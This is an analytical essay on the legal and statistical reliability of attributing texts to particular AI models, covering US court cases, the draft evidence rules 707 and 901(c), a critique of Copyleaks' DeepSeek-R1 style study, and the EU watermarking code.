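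The university told the court that Turnitin was "reliable, accurate and an important tool", according to Newsday. It also relied on the professor's judgement after grading thousands of papers over ten years, an argument familiar from hair comparison. Justice Marber did not rule on either point. The decision turned instead on four failings:

- After the university found against the student, the professor emailed him. He wrote that he had expected the integrity office to make its own decision, and he encouraged the student to contest the finding. The judge thought this undermined the accusation.
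- The official who decided the case also decided the appeal.
- That official did not consider the two detector results in the student's favour.
- The student did not get the adviser that the university's code promised him.

*Newby* is therefore weak legal support for the claim that Turnitin is unreliable. A university that had the same score but followed a fair procedure might have won. In *Harris v. Adams* (2024), a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to order a high school to undo a student's punishment. A detector had flagged the student's history project, but the teacher had also found that he spent about 52 minutes in the document, far less than his classmates, and that some of the books he cited did not exist. The judge didn't need to decide how accurate the detector was, because the other evidence was strong.

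Complaints bodies have also focused on procedure. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator handles student complaints in England and Wales. In a case described in Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool*, it found that a university had not properly considered a student's planning notes for an essay. The university reconsidered the case and found no misconduct. The law firm Steptoe advises American universities not to treat a detector's result as decisive and to let students challenge its reliability.

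Copyright cases have produced little guidance on detection, because claimants have usually named the system they used. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), for example, Stephen Thaler listed his own AI system as the author of a picture, and the dispute was over whether a machine can legally be an author.

No court appears to have ruled on whether an expert may attribute a disputed text, image or recording to a particular AI model. *Newby* has the closest facts, since the professor accused the student of using Grammarly's AI specifically. But Turnitin's score did not identify Grammarly, which the student had mentioned himself.

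In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York case, an expert had checked a damages calculation with Microsoft Copilot but couldn't recall the prompt or explain how Copilot reached its answer. The judge tried Copilot and got a different figure each time, according to materials that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) published for its May meeting. The court found no evidence that Copilot was reliable for this purpose. The case did not concern authorship, but an investigator who asks Claude once who wrote an essay and keeps no record would face the same objection.

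### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 covers expert witnesses. A party might instead offer a detector's report through an employee who ran the detector but doesn't know how it works. The report would then face only the rules on authenticity, which require much less proof. In *United States v. Gafford* (2025), a woman had traced stolen mail with an Apple AirTag. To show that the device worked, she testified that she had first mailed one to her brother and it had arrived. The appeals court accepted this. A single successful trial is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95 percent, by the method used earlier for clean tests, though the AirTag's basic reliability was hardly in doubt.

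The court in *United States v. Gogic* (2025) was harder to satisfy. Prosecutors offered messages that European police had intercepted and decrypted, with a certificate that the files were copied from a storage device. The judge also wanted evidence of how the messages got onto the device and whether they were accurate.

In August 2025 the federal rules committee published a proposal to close the gap. That version of Rule 707 covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert. If Rule 702 would have applied to the same opinion from a witness, the evidence had to meet Rule 702's four requirements. The proposal exempted "simple scientific instruments", such as thermometers.

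Of the 59 public comments on the proposal, three supported it outright, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed it because AI output often functions like expert testimony. Critics found "machine-generated" too broad and "simple scientific instruments" too vague. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argued that the text would encourage unreliable evidence because it appeared to let parties present machine opinions without an expert. At a January 2026 hearing of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, one witness objected that readers would have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into terms for algorithms.

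The committee's reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, replied that separate standards would make little sense because the same AI output would be subject to one test if an expert relied on it and another if no expert did. This answers the demand for a free-standing rule well, but it doesn't address the concern about doing without experts.

The committee's redraft of May 2026 addresses that concern. It covers "artificial intelligence" instead of machine-generated evidence and restates the four requirements in its own text. It also adds that the party offering the evidence would have to give the other side reasonable notice and would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. Other proof in place of an expert would be allowed only in exceptional circumstances.

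The draft note that accompanies the new text is similar to the validation procedure for voices. Judges would consider whether anyone had validated the system in circumstances similar to those of the case, whether its training data represented the relevant population, whether its output could be reproduced, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party had access to it. Anthropic's restrictions on access to its watermark detector would therefore count against the detector, unless the company let the student's expert use it. A system that nobody can explain could still qualify if validation studies showed a low error rate, which is sensible for neural classifiers.

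Even so, the committee decided on May 7 not to publish the redraft for comment, because it wanted to hear from technical experts first. It reported this decision to its parent committee in June. Any version of Rule 707 is more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

### Draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes

Rule 707 would apply when everyone agrees that evidence came from AI. A second draft rule, 901(c), would cover evidence that one party presents as genuine and the other calls a deepfake. Today, the party offering a recording needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it authentic, and testimony from a witness who recognises the voice is usually enough.

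The draft has two steps. The challenger must first produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated all or part of the item. If the challenger succeeds, the other side must persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. A witness who recognises the voice in a recording would not normally be enough at this stage, because a good clone could fool that witness.

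Attribution could matter at the first step. If OpenAI's public checker finds the company's signed credential on a supposed photograph of a crash, the challenger has good grounds for an inquiry. But the photograph could be genuine and only edited with OpenAI's software, and that possibility would still have to be ruled out. Finding no credential or watermark would do little to show that the photograph is authentic at the second step.

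The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, surveyed federal judges in January 2026, and 931 (45 percent) replied. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of them had faced a challenge to evidence as a deepfake. An unsupported claim that something is a deepfake would fail in most of their courtrooms, according to Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges*.

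The survey could count only the fakes that somebody challenged. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Texas case that one judge mentioned in a reply. An informant had given the government fabricated audiovisual material that led to an indictment, and prosecutors later dropped the case. Nobody has established that AI produced the material, but the case shows that fabricated evidence can lead to criminal charges without a forensic test.

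The committee met again in Boston on October 15, 2026, and heard from a panel on deepfakes. Shira Anderson, a policy counsel at OpenAI, told it that she did not expect any scientific method to be able to detect AI images in the future. Anderson works on provenance standards, and her statement was a forecast rather than a measurement. Capra had proposed a list of facts that could support a challenge, including missing metadata, a missing original file and gaps in the record of who held it. Brinsa points out that most of these concern the file's history rather than anything a viewer could see.

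Rule 901(c) was still an unapproved working draft when the committee met, and there is no report that the committee advanced either proposal afterwards. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. Ontario is moving faster. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that the province's Civil Rules Committee has drafted rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes and expected to release the text in November.

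### The 600-word essay under Rule 702

Suppose a university allows ChatGPT but bans Claude, and expels a student for using Claude on her 600-word essay. She sues in federal court, and the jury has to decide whether she used Claude. The university calls an expert who gave the essay to Fable 5.2 and got the answer "Anthropic".

**Help to the jury.** The evidence helps the jury if the student says she used ChatGPT, because the only dispute is then which model wrote the essay. It doesn't help if she says she used Kimi K3, because Fable 5.2 mistakes that model for Claude, or if she says she wrote the essay herself, because the expert hasn't tested that possibility.

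**Sufficient facts or data.** The expert can cite the test by Desai and colleagues, in which Fable 5.2 almost always distinguished between texts from Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's models. But models wrote those texts, and the student may have rewritten parts of hers. The expert also needs evidence of which models students at this university use. Without it, the expert has no basis for choosing between the likelihood ratios of 54 and 6 calculated earlier for two invented student populations.

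**Reliable principles and methods.** Anyone with access to Fable 5.2 can test this method, and its error rates have been measured. It has no agreed prompt or procedure, and nothing suggests that forensic scientists generally accept it. A judge could reasonably find it reliable for telling Claude from ChatGPT but not from every other model. To avoid the problem in *Weber*, the expert would need to have chosen the prompt before testing, repeated the test and kept every answer.

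**Reliable application.** The expert should have mixed the essay with others from known sources and used the version of Fable that the validation covered. The opinion must also claim no more than the results support. Testimony that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the essay would fail because Fable 5.2 seldom identifies the exact model correctly. Testimony that Claude wrote every word would also fail.

A judge should exclude the statement "Claude wrote this essay" if it rests only on the published data. A narrower opinion would have a fair chance of being admitted if the university had tested the method on essays that its own students generated and edited. The expert could then tell the jury how much more often Fable 5.2 outputs "Anthropic" for Claude's essays than for ChatGPT's, and state that the comparison excludes other models.

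Anthropic's watermark detector is better suited to excluding other models, but if it gave a positive result, the judge would have no published error rate to assess. An Anthropic employee could testify to the error rate and provide the data behind it, and the student's expert would need a chance to check both.

### Weight, and how well people judge synthetic media

Admissible evidence may still be too weak to meet the standard of proof. Suppose the jury thinks, from the rest of the evidence, that there is a 1 in 10 chance that the student used Claude. A likelihood ratio of 54 raises this to 86 percent, which is enough in a civil case, where the standard is more likely than not. A ratio of 6 raises it to only 40 percent. The criminal standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt, would require a probability considerably higher than 86 percent.

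Garrett, Scurich and Crozier (2020) had mock jurors read firearms testimony in which the examiner's conclusion varied in strength. More cautious wording made little difference to their verdicts, except when the examiner said only that the gun could not be excluded. If real jurors behave similarly, a ruling like *Abruquah* may change the expert's testimony but have little effect on what the jury believes. Rule 707's draft note recommends that judges warn jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable because a machine produced it, but the mock-jury result is a reason to doubt that a warning would be enough.

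Jurors' own examination of the evidence cannot replace expert testing. Diel and colleagues (2024) combined 56 papers on how well people detect deepfakes and found an average accuracy of about 56 percent, not significantly better than guessing. In an experiment on faces, Nightingale and Farid (2022) found people were right 48 percent of the time without training and 59 percent after training with feedback. Most of these studies used older generators, so they probably overstate how well people would do today.

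Identifying the speaker is a separate problem. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) played people pairs of short voice recordings and asked whether the speaker was the same. When one recording was an AI clone of the other speaker, listeners judged it to be the same person about 80 percent of the time. A juror who relies on recognising a defendant's voice on a tape could therefore easily be fooled by a good clone. The two practising examiners whom Malinka and colleagues tested also sometimes missed clones.

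All of these studies concern detection or the recognition of a person. None measures whether a juror can tell Claude's prose from ChatGPT's by reading it, so a court has no error rate for that judgement. A lawyer who shows the jury two passages and asks them to notice the similarity would be relying on the kind of comparison that courts once allowed with bite marks, but with no expert to cross-examine.

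## What a credible claim reports, tested on a published one

Jurors and disciplinary panels can't judge an attribution from the writing itself, so they depend on what the investigator tells them about the method. The table lists twelve things a credible claim should include and what goes wrong when one is missing.

| What to report | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The two hypotheses | Readers take evidence against one alternative, such as ChatGPT, as evidence against all of them |
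| The level of source: provider, family, version or weights | A result that points to Anthropic turns into an accusation about Claude Opus 5.5 |
| The relevant population | Models that the accused could have used, such as Kimi K3, never enter the calculation |
| The test data and how well they match the case | Readers apply an error rate for unedited news articles to an edited essay |
| The number of independent tests | Thirty answers to one prompt pass for thirty tests |
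| Both error rates, with intervals | "No false positives" in 50 tests hides a possible rate of 6 percent |
| The likelihood ratio and its calibration | Readers take a score of 98 percent for a 98 percent chance of guilt |
| The treatment of inconclusive answers | The tester can improve the error rates by leaving out the hard cases |
| The adversary tested | Nobody knows whether one paraphrase or one forgery defeats the method |
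| Model versions and dates | People cite last year's error rate for this year's detector |
| Who ran the test | Readers can't allow for the tester's interest in the result |
| The exact wording of the conclusion | "Similar in style" becomes "copied" as others repeat it |

Anyone who has validated a method already has most of this information, so reporting it takes little extra work.

### The claim about DeepSeek-R1

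In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step. Media reports suggested that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models to make R1. Fortune (2025) pointed out that OpenAI could find this hard to prove without DeepSeek's internal data.

A style classifier needs no such data. On March 3, 2025, Copyleaks (2025) announced that 74.2 percent of DeepSeek-R1's texts matched OpenAI's style. It took this as a sign of "possible reliance" on OpenAI's model during training. It added that if DeepSeek had distilled the model without permission, it may have misled the market and contributed to Nvidia's $593 billion single-day loss.

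Bitton, Bitton and Nisan (2025), in *Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, describe the method behind the announcement. They trained three classifiers of different designs, each on its own random sample of English texts from the Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI model families. Each classifier assigns a text to one of the four families. If all three agree, the system reports that family. Otherwise, it reports "no agreement". The researchers chose this rule because they considered a false attribution much worse than a missing one.

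They tested the system on 50,000 new texts from each of the four families. They then drew 13,000 prompts from four public collections and tested the system on the responses to them from four models outside those families. The table shows how often the system answered "OpenAI". The likelihood ratios, calculated from the published results, compare OpenAI's models with each of the other sources.

| Source of the texts | Answer: OpenAI | Answer: another family | No agreement | Likelihood ratio of the answer "OpenAI" |
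|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 98.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% | |
| Claude, Gemini and Llama | 0.05% | 99.0% | 1.0% | 1,900 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.2% | 0.1% | 25.7% | 1.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 26% | 8.8% | 65% | 3.8 |
| Phi-4 | 0.7% at most | 0.7% at most | 99.3% | At least 140 |
| Grok-1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | Over 4,000 |

### The twelve items applied to Copyleaks

| Item | What the paper and the announcement report |
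|---|---|
| Hypotheses | For authorship, one of four families against the other three. For training, no stated alternative to reliance on OpenAI |
| Level of source | Family |
| Relevant population | Four families, which don't include DeepSeek |
| Test data | 200,000 English texts, with no description of their length, genre or prompts |
| Independent tests | The number of texts but not the number of different prompts |
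| Error rates | A false positive rate of 0.04 percent and the counts needed to work out the misses, but no intervals |
| Likelihood ratio and calibration | Neither |
| Inconclusive answers | Counted in full, then left out of the headline rates |
| Adversary | None |
| Versions and dates | Names of the four outside models, but no versions for the four families |
| Who ran the test | Three researchers at Copyleaks, which sells AI detectors |
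| Wording | "Strong stylistic similarity" in the paper, "possible reliance" in the announcement |

Some of the gaps make little difference. The system wrongly attributed 78 of the 150,000 texts by Claude, Gemini and Llama to OpenAI, so the 95 percent interval for the false positive rate is only 0.04 to 0.07 percent if the texts are independent. Leaving out the inconclusive answers hardly changes that rate. It reduces the miss rate for OpenAI's texts from 1.4 to 0.14 percent, but Bitton and colleagues report how many texts they left out, so readers can recalculate the rate with those texts included.

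The choice of population matters far more. If the question is who wrote a text, every "OpenAI" answer for a text by R1 is a false positive. The announcement therefore contains two false positive rates, 0.04 percent for the families in training and 74.2 percent for DeepSeek-R1. It presents the lower rate as a sign of accuracy on text "from both known and unknown AI models", although the researchers measured that rate only on known ones. In their test, 99.8 percent of the "OpenAI" answers were correct. Adding an equal number of texts by R1 would lower that to 57 percent. Even if R1 wrote only 1 percent of the alternative texts, the likelihood ratio would fall from 1,900 to about 120.

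Unanimous voting provides less protection than it seems to. The three classifiers were wrong on 1.6, 0.6 and 2.4 percent of the test texts. If their errors were independent, all three would be expected to be wrong together on fewer than one of the 200,000 texts, but they agreed on a wrong family for 234. Bitton and colleagues acknowledge that the errors are not entirely independent. They also expected the classifiers to disagree about unfamiliar models, but the classifiers mostly agreed about R1.

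The system's performance on edited text is unknown. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr et al., 2026) measured this for a different classifier, which chose among eight models. It was right 81 percent of the time on the original responses, but 56 percent after another model had paraphrased them and the researchers had removed formatting, punctuation and the opening and closing words. Guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. This matters less for the claim about DeepSeek, which concerns unedited output, than for anyone who uses such a classifier on a student's essay.

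### One model is one test

The claim about training needs different evidence from a claim about authorship. The 13,000 prompts are enough to estimate how often the system labels R1's texts "OpenAI", but they all test the same model. To calculate a likelihood ratio for whether R1 was trained on OpenAI's outputs, a researcher would need many models with known training histories. The ratio would be the probability of such a high "OpenAI" rate among models trained on OpenAI's outputs, divided by the probability of such a rate among models that were not.

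Copyleaks had one useful case of this kind, and its system missed it. Copyleaks wrote in its announcement that Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, showed "no resemblance to any known model", and that this confirmed "its independent training". But Microsoft's own researchers had already described OpenAI's GPT-4o as Phi-4's teacher in *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024). Synthetic text made up 40 percent of Phi-4's main training data. A later stage used about 850,000 pairs of better and worse responses, which came from GPT-4o, another GPT-4 model and Phi-4 itself, with GPT-4o as the judge. Bitton and colleagues cite this report in their paper.

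The 99.3 percent "no agreement" for Phi-4 doesn't show a lack of resemblance either. Each classifier must name a family, so two of the three could have answered "OpenAI" for all of those texts. The paper doesn't report each classifier's results on the outside models. If the classifiers had picked families at random, all three would have agreed on about 6 percent of the texts. Agreement on 0.7 percent or less means they consistently leaned towards different families.

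Differences in settings or formatting may partly explain this. The researchers ran Phi-4 and Grok-1, the two models with almost no agreement, on their own computers and used an online service for Mixtral and R1. Grok-1 is also a poor comparison for a chatbot. According to xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1*, the published model is a raw version that the company had not tuned for dialogue. Such models tend to continue a prompt rather than answer it.

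Mixtral is the most informative of the other three. The system labelled 26 percent of Mixtral's texts "OpenAI", 500 times the rate for Claude, Gemini and Llama. Either Mixtral also learned from OpenAI's models or the system often gives that label to texts from models that didn't. The announcement doesn't mention Mixtral.

### Why R1 might resemble OpenAI's models

**Distillation.** DeepSeek may have trained R1 on answers from OpenAI's models. Ko and colleagues provide the best support for this reading. Their classifier matched most texts from six openly distilled models to the right teacher. The case of Phi-4 suggests that Copyleaks' system doesn't always match a distilled model's texts to its teacher.

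R1 could have learned OpenAI's style from web pages where other people had posted ChatGPT's answers. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek's explanation that the base model behind R1 was trained on ordinary web pages and e-books, some of which contained many answers by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not intentionally include synthetic data from OpenAI in the final phase of this training. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), DeepSeek also told the referees of its *Nature* paper that R1 had not copied OpenAI's reasoning examples. DeepSeek has an interest in this account and hasn't published the data. Stanford CRFM adds that DeepSeek's disclosure doesn't fully explain where the data for the later stages came from.

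Two companies that train on the same public pages, or prefer the same layout, can end up with similar models even if neither uses the other's output. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) cites an experiment by Sun and colleagues in which formatting marks alone, such as those for headings and lists, identified which of five chatbots wrote a text with 73.1 percent accuracy. Bitton and colleagues did not investigate which features their classifiers rely on, so similar use of bullet points could explain part of the match.

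Each classifier had to choose among four candidates that did not include DeepSeek, so OpenAI's style may simply have been the closest match. Claude's style was likewise the closest match for Kimi K2.6 when Ko and colleagues gave their classifier three candidates.

The choice of prompts could also have raised the figure. One of the four collections, alpaca-gpt4, pairs its prompts with answers by GPT-4. If those pairs were among the web pages DeepSeek collected, R1's answers may resemble those of OpenAI's models more on these prompts than on new ones.

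Copyleaks was more careful about these possibilities in some places than in others. The paper says only that the similarity "raises questions regarding its causes", and recommends work on more models, languages and classifiers. Nisan told Windows Central, in *Is DeepSeek's AI a brand-new secondhand ChatGPT?*, that the similarity "doesn't definitively prove" that DeepSeek's model is a derivative and that the research concerned only writing style. He also called for an investigation of the training data. The same article described the result as a "74.2% resemblance", but 74.2% is the share of texts that received a label, not a measure of how similar the texts are. Digital Journal repeated the claim about accuracy on unknown models.

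### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A researcher could start with a model trained only on text from before ChatGPT, then train copies of it on different answers to the same questions:

| What the copy learns from | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Answers that OpenAI's models wrote for the experiment | Distillation |
| Answers collected from recent web pages, including any AI text on them | AI text on the web |
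| Human answers from before ChatGPT | Shared training data |
| The same human answers, with OpenAI's typical headings and lists | Shared layout |
| Answers by a model from outside the four families | Forced choice |

All the copies would then answer new prompts, and the unchanged Copyleaks system would label their answers. If only the first copy reached an "OpenAI" rate near 74 percent, a high rate would be good evidence of distillation. If the second did too, the system couldn't distinguish deliberate copying from exposure to the web. A high rate for the last copy would suggest that the system usually labels unfamiliar chatbots "OpenAI". The researcher would have to repeat the experiment with several starting models, because each copy counts as only one test.

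An easier check is to add DeepSeek and an "other" category to the classifiers' list and see how many "OpenAI" answers remain. This would show the effect of the forced choice, but it couldn't rule out that DeepSeek was distilled from an OpenAI model. Modarres and colleagues trained classifiers to tell three distilled models from their teachers, and the classifiers were right 75, 78 and more than 99 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A distilled model can therefore resemble its teacher more than it resembles any other model on a list and still be distinguishable from its teacher.

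Even the full experiment couldn't establish how DeepSeek obtained any OpenAI text, since the text might have come from a public dataset. Establishing that would require DeepSeek's training records or OpenAI's records of who used its service. On the published evidence, R1's writing resembled that of OpenAI's models more than that of Claude, Gemini or Llama. The resemblance was a good reason to look for such records, but weak evidence of distillation.

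### What the EU code asks of providers

Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June 2026, sets out one way to comply. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, and those accepting the section for providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026).

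The code requires marks, so a provider can't comply with it by using a classifier like Copyleaks'. It allows "forensic detection", which looks for traces in unmarked content, only as an optional extra, because such methods were not yet mature enough to meet the Act's requirements.

Three of its measures cover the same ground as the table of twelve items:

- **Measure 3.2, reliability.** Providers must measure how accurately they detect their marks in unaltered content, and how this changes with the content's length, diversity and meaning. They have to show low error rates on their own marked content and on other content, as far as possible with data they didn't use in development.
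- **Measure 3.3, robustness.** They must repeat the measurements after ordinary changes, which for text include paraphrasing, word substitution and translation into another language and back. They must also test deliberate attacks, including the copying of marks to misrepresent where content came from.
- **Measure 4.2, testing.** They must test before release and regularly afterwards, under conditions that represent real use. Until recognised benchmarks exist, they may use internal ones and industry best practice. Independent experts are optional.

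These measures cover test data and adversaries well. Including forgery is a strength, since most research has concentrated on removal. The statistical requirements are much weaker. The code sets no maximum error rate and doesn't require intervals, likelihood ratios or a rule for counting uncertain answers. Testing on other companies' AI text is optional, even though a model trained on marked output can inherit the mark. Providers choose which attacks are plausible enough to test.

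The results may also stay private, because the code doesn't require providers to publish their error rates, although market surveillance authorities can request their compliance documents. Internal testing is a reasonable stopgap while there are no recognised benchmarks, and a general forensic standard such as ISO 21043 can't supply them. But a disciplinary panel can't calculate a likelihood ratio from a provider's signature on the code.

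The code exempts text shorter than 200 tokens, the length at which it considers "a basic level of reliability" possible, but it doesn't specify an error rate for that level. The 600-word essay is about 900 tokens, so a signatory's model should normally mark it. According to the code, watermarks in ordinary text may be less reliable than other marks. The code lets providers restrict the detector to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists, researchers and educational organisations, until better text detectors become standard. Anthropic restricts access to the detector for Claude's watermark along these lines, so the student would have to find an eligible expert to check a result for her.

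Three smaller rules would help her. The detector must report whether its result comes from metadata, a watermark or something else. On request, it must also supply a signed record that identifies the detector, the exact content and the time. If a provider replaces its detector, the new one must still detect older marks, so an expert could repeat the check months later.

### Two conclusions about the 600-word essay

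Suppose again that the university accuses the student of using Claude, that she says she used ChatGPT, and that Fable 5.2 has answered "Anthropic". An overstated report would read:

> Forensic AI analysis, which is 99 percent accurate, confirms that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote this essay.

The 99 percent covers only three labs, and Fable 5.2 can't reliably identify a version. "Confirms" is also too strong, because the panel has to weigh the other evidence.

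A supportable report needs a test that matches the case. Suppose the university asked student volunteers to produce 600 essays for similar assignments, half with Claude and half with ChatGPT, each from a different prompt and edited as they normally would. With invented results, its report could read:

> The university says that Claude generated this essay, and the student says that ChatGPT did. On December 3, 2026, Fable 5.2 returned "Anthropic" for the essay. We estimate that this result is 94 times as probable if Claude generated the essay as if ChatGPT did (95 percent interval: 30 to 290). In our test, Fable 5.2 returned "Anthropic" for 282 of 300 Claude essays, a miss rate of 6 percent (interval: 4 to 9), and for 3 of 300 ChatGPT essays, a false positive rate of 1 percent (interval: 0.2 to 2.9). We counted "unknown" as a negative answer. The university's testing office ran the test in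 November 2026, and the student's expert has the essays, the prompts, the model versions and every answer. We did not test essays that students had disguised or rewritten with a second chatbot. The result does not identify a version of Claude, or show whether the student wrote the essay herself or used another company's model, such as Kimi K3.

If the student later says she used Kimi K3, the ratio of 94 would no longer apply. The university would have to repeat the test with essays by that model or rely on other evidence, such as her essay's editing history.
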